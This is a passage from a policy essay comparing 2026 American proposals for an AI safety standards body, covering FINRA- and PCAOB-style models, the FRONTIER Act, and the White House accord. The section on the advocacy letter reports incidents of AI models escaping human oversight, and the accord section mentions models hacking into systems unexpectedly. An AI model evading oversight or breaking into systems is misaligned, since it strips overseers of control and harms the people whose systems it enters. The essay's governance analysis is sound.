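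Expert drafting therefore seems to have changed how companies influenced the code more than it removed their influence. Companies could no longer block a draft from inside the committee, which probably helped the code appear within a year. They could still lobby the governments and officials around the drafters, and refuse to sign the finished code. The Commission could reduce the lobbying advantage fairly easily in any revision by publishing the workshop minutes, giving other groups workshops in the same round, and having the drafters explain each important change. How much influence companies gain from the option not to sign depends on whether they expect the Commission to enforce the Act against those that don't.

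## American proposals of 2026 for an AI standards body

Congress has not yet set safety standards for the most advanced AI models. In 2026, company leaders, lawmakers, academics and campaigners proposed competing plans for who should write them. Hardly any of the plans would divide committee seats among the affected interests, as ANSI's rule does. Most focus on how much power the AI companies should have and do not specify who else should have a say.

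### A self-regulatory body for AI

The plan that got the most attention was *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, released on July 14 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for securities brokers. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026), and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

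The new body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier" and would develop tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. At first, companies would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

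Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. Developers who publish their models for anyone to copy may want different release rules than Google does, so the open-source seats would provide some balance between producers. The essay doesn't specify how many seats there would be, who would fill them or how the board would vote, and it doesn't mention users, workers or consumers. Kahn (2026) presumes in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI companies would have seats too.

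The best reason for industry funding is that testing these models takes a lot of computing power and scarce, expensive experts. Hassabis wants to update the tests as often as every quarter, which would be hard for an agency that had to take public comments on each change. The government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had trouble keeping a director. Kahn reports that one resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because that person had worked at Anthropic.

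Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the EU code, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise roadmap for making them mandatory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan. Bloomberg reported in July that this plan would put the body under the SEC. By September, the law professor Stavros Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan for a body that would report to a Treasury official (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). The plan may have changed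 in between, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

### How FINRA and the audit regulator limit industry seats

FINRA's main protection against capture is that public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board. But its by-laws let brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms.

An AI board on this model could have five governors from AI companies and six from the public. The industry share would exceed ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards if the five companies shared an interest. The industry governors could also win a vote six to five with the support of one public governor. The public governors would qualify mainly by not working in the industry, so all six could be retired officials or computer scientists, leaving nobody to represent job applicants or hospital patients.

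*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also raises a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA. Public members can acquire conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities can gradually move away from the public's even if the number of seats stays the same.

Critics say FINRA treats brokers too gently. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, while SLCG, an economics consultancy, identified at least 13 that it thought should qualify. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, and it used only public information. But even if only a few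 of the 13 belonged on the list, FINRA's count of zero is hard to explain.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct soon found work at another firm. FINRA keeps these records and can bar people from the industry, so the results suggest that it could have been stricter. They don't show that a government agency would have done better with the same advisers.

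#### The PCAOB

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, who had mostly regulated themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives it five full-time members, whom the SEC appoints. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants. No member may receive money from an accounting firm, apart from fixed payments such as a pension. Public companies and brokers pay for the board, and the SEC approves its budget and rules.

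The PCAOB's limit is much stricter than FINRA's, because PCAOB members can have industry experience but can't represent the industry. Like FINRA, the PCAOB has no seats for particular outside interests, such as pension savers.

The evidence for the PCAOB is also better. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't because their governments kept its inspectors out. Those it could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, and the study tests inspections rather than board membership. Still, it is evidence that an outside inspector with legal powers can change what auditors do.

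The rules for board members didn't protect the staff from industry influence. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, from PCAOB employees and from former employees it had hired. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Experts at an AI regulator would face the same temptation, since the companies they test would be their obvious next employers. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that people don't treat testing AI as a step towards a job at an AI company.

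### An independent board on the accounting model

Gadinis proposes that an independent board write the safety standard and that outside auditors check whether each company has followed it. Companies would have no seats on the board, and no government agency would oversee them.

Gadinis starts from *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision, and reads it as giving the president control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve and the power to fire any AI regulator at will. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In Gadinis's view, the reliability of a government standard would depend on who was president.

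Gadinis's model is international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and for 25 years it was a sort of club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of regulators gained a veto over the choice of the foundation's trustees, who appoint the board, but no power over the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

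This history also supports the case for government power. The club reformed because a regulator could withhold something the club wanted, and companies must follow the standards because governments require them to. An AI board would need the same help from the agencies that Gadinis distrusts.

Private boards can also give way to politicians. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee told the chair of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the American equivalent, to relax the rules on valuing banks' assets or Congress would act. The board voted to relax them three weeks later. It may have had good technical reasons, but its independence didn't protect it from being rushed.

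The SEC dismissed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, and the next permanent chair resigned at the SEC chairman's request in 2025. If one American agency approved the members of an AI board, a president who controlled the agency could shape the board through those appointments. The accounting foundation is better protected because the regulators who approve its trustees come from several countries.

### Standards set by government

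On September 16, the day before Gadinis's article appeared, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the opposite advice to the leaders of the Senate. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies.

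Their strongest reason is that when disclosure is voluntary, companies decide what to reveal, so the public can't tell whether they are following their own rules. They point to incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight, and argue that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

A balance requirement would open committee seats to consumer and public interest groups, yet they don't ask for seats in the letter. This would make sense if they expect to be outnumbered or overworked on a committee. If the government set the standards, they could comment on a draft regulation, lobby Congress and sue.

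Gadinis's objection about presidential control also applies to this plan, though ordinary rulemaking provides some protection. A president could replace the official who wrote a regulation, but to repeal it the agency would normally have to take public comments again and give reasons a court would accept. These requirements wouldn't help if the agency stopped enforcing the regulation.

Some company leaders also favour a government regulator. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

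The executive branch already sets some AI standards. Defense One (2026) reported that an executive order in June gave the White House science office, NIST and other agencies 60 days to create a classified process for evaluating advanced models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the White House now runs what amounts to a licensing system, without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. If so, government control has not given the public a larger role in drafting standards.

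#### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. The bill would establish CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. CAISI would write voluntary standards on AI security, have $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and be able to charge fees, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It could also pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows, which partly answers the argument that only industry can afford them.

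The draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to check it. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

The summary doesn't mention any balance of interests in writing CAISI's standards, although an annual workshop on data about AI and jobs would have to include economists, AI experts, industry, labour organisations and officials with diverse viewpoints. Unions would therefore be guaranteed a place in discussing employment statistics but not in writing safety standards.

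According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, which they introduced on July 23 with four co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than the earlier draft by making some of the government's requirements binding. A new under secretary of commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The public could comment on them first.

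Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That definition leaves much to judgement. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of the accident at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and approves the safeguards, while one who puts it at 10% expects a loss of $100 billion and doesn't. Honest experts could easily disagree this much, because it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party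 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes.

Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. Developers could then choose the verifier whose methods suited them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this sort of arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them.

The bill partly addresses this problem. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding, and it can lose its licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits, unless wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A lenient verifier would therefore be more likely to be penalised by the under secretary than successfully sued by people harmed by a model it approved.

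The under secretary could form expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. These panels would probably be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires fairly balanced membership, unless the final law exempted them.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out another limit. The under secretary could raise the amount of computing power that brings a model under the bill, but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

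The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it has apparently not advanced since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The Senate was still working on its own framework in mid-September. According to Gadinis, Majority Leader John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release, while Bernie Sanders wanted to pause development until a new cabinet agency was in place.

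### Who would decide and who would pay

The table compares the plans that are specific enough to examine, along with the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. The row for Gadinis is based on the assumption that an AI board would copy the international accounting board.

| Plan | Who appoints | Whose seats it specifies | Who decides | Who pays | Who can overrule |
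|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Not specified | Technical experts and open-source developers | The board, under unspecified voting rules | Mostly industry | A federal overseer with unspecified powers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not specified | Allied governments and public interest groups | Not specified | Non-industry money for standards, industry money for testing tools | Not specified |
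| Gadinis | Trustees approved by regulators | Independent full-time members only | The board | Industry, through a foundation | Nobody directly, but governments choose whether to require the standards |
| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce secretary | None | CAISI's director | Taxpayers, developers and verifiers | Companies can ignore the standards because they are voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | None | The under secretary, after public comment | Developers pay some fees and hire the verifiers | Courts and Congress |
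| White House accord | Each company | None | Each company | Each company | Nobody outside the company |

Only Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for groups that represent the public. They argue that people won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They add that allied governments will be reluctant to accept standards from an American body funded by industry.

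The 2026 proposals would separate writing standards from building shared testing tools and from the testing itself, rather than rely on balanced membership alone. AI companies could pay for the tools, but no company money should influence the standards. Organisations with a record of public service would do the testing. For example, RAND, which has experience of classified research, could be paired with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has knowledge of civil rights. Companies that promised money would have to promise access to their models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

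This is the most careful of the plans, but the article doesn't identify who would supply the neutral money. A foundation that wanted AI development to slow down, or one with shares in AI companies, would have an interest too. If taxpayers funded the body instead, Congress and the president could cut its budget if they disliked its standards. Even with neutral money, the people writing the standards would need to learn from the companies how the models work, as the drafters of the EU code did.

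### The standards due on January 31

None of these plans is in force, so the nearest thing to a new American standard is the White House accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

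On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then announced that the signatories had committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The controls should monitor whether models behave as intended, especially whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

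Each company appears to be writing these standards itself, for its own use. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the standards among the things each company has committed to have in place, and neither the White House's wording nor the list of deadlines mentions a shared text or a drafting committee. One company could meet the deadline with a standard that counts any use of a password the model wasn't given as a failure, and another with a standard that counts only break-ins at other firms.

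The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company should hire an external auditor by December 31, a month before the standards are due, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. An independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by January 31 to review compliance, and the standards might not be completed until that day.

No balance requirement seems to apply. ANSI's rule doesn't cover a company's internal rules. The Federal Advisory Committee Act probably doesn't apply either, because the task force members named so far are federal officials and the companies are making rules for themselves.

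Trump said in September that he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't say who would sit on it. The Act would require fairly balanced membership if the board had outside members and only gave advice, but might not if its decisions were binding.

The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did so after January, officials would probably start from the standards the companies had already written. Gadinis argues that the same thing happened in Europe, where lawmakers copied much of the AI Act's system from the companies' own procedures.
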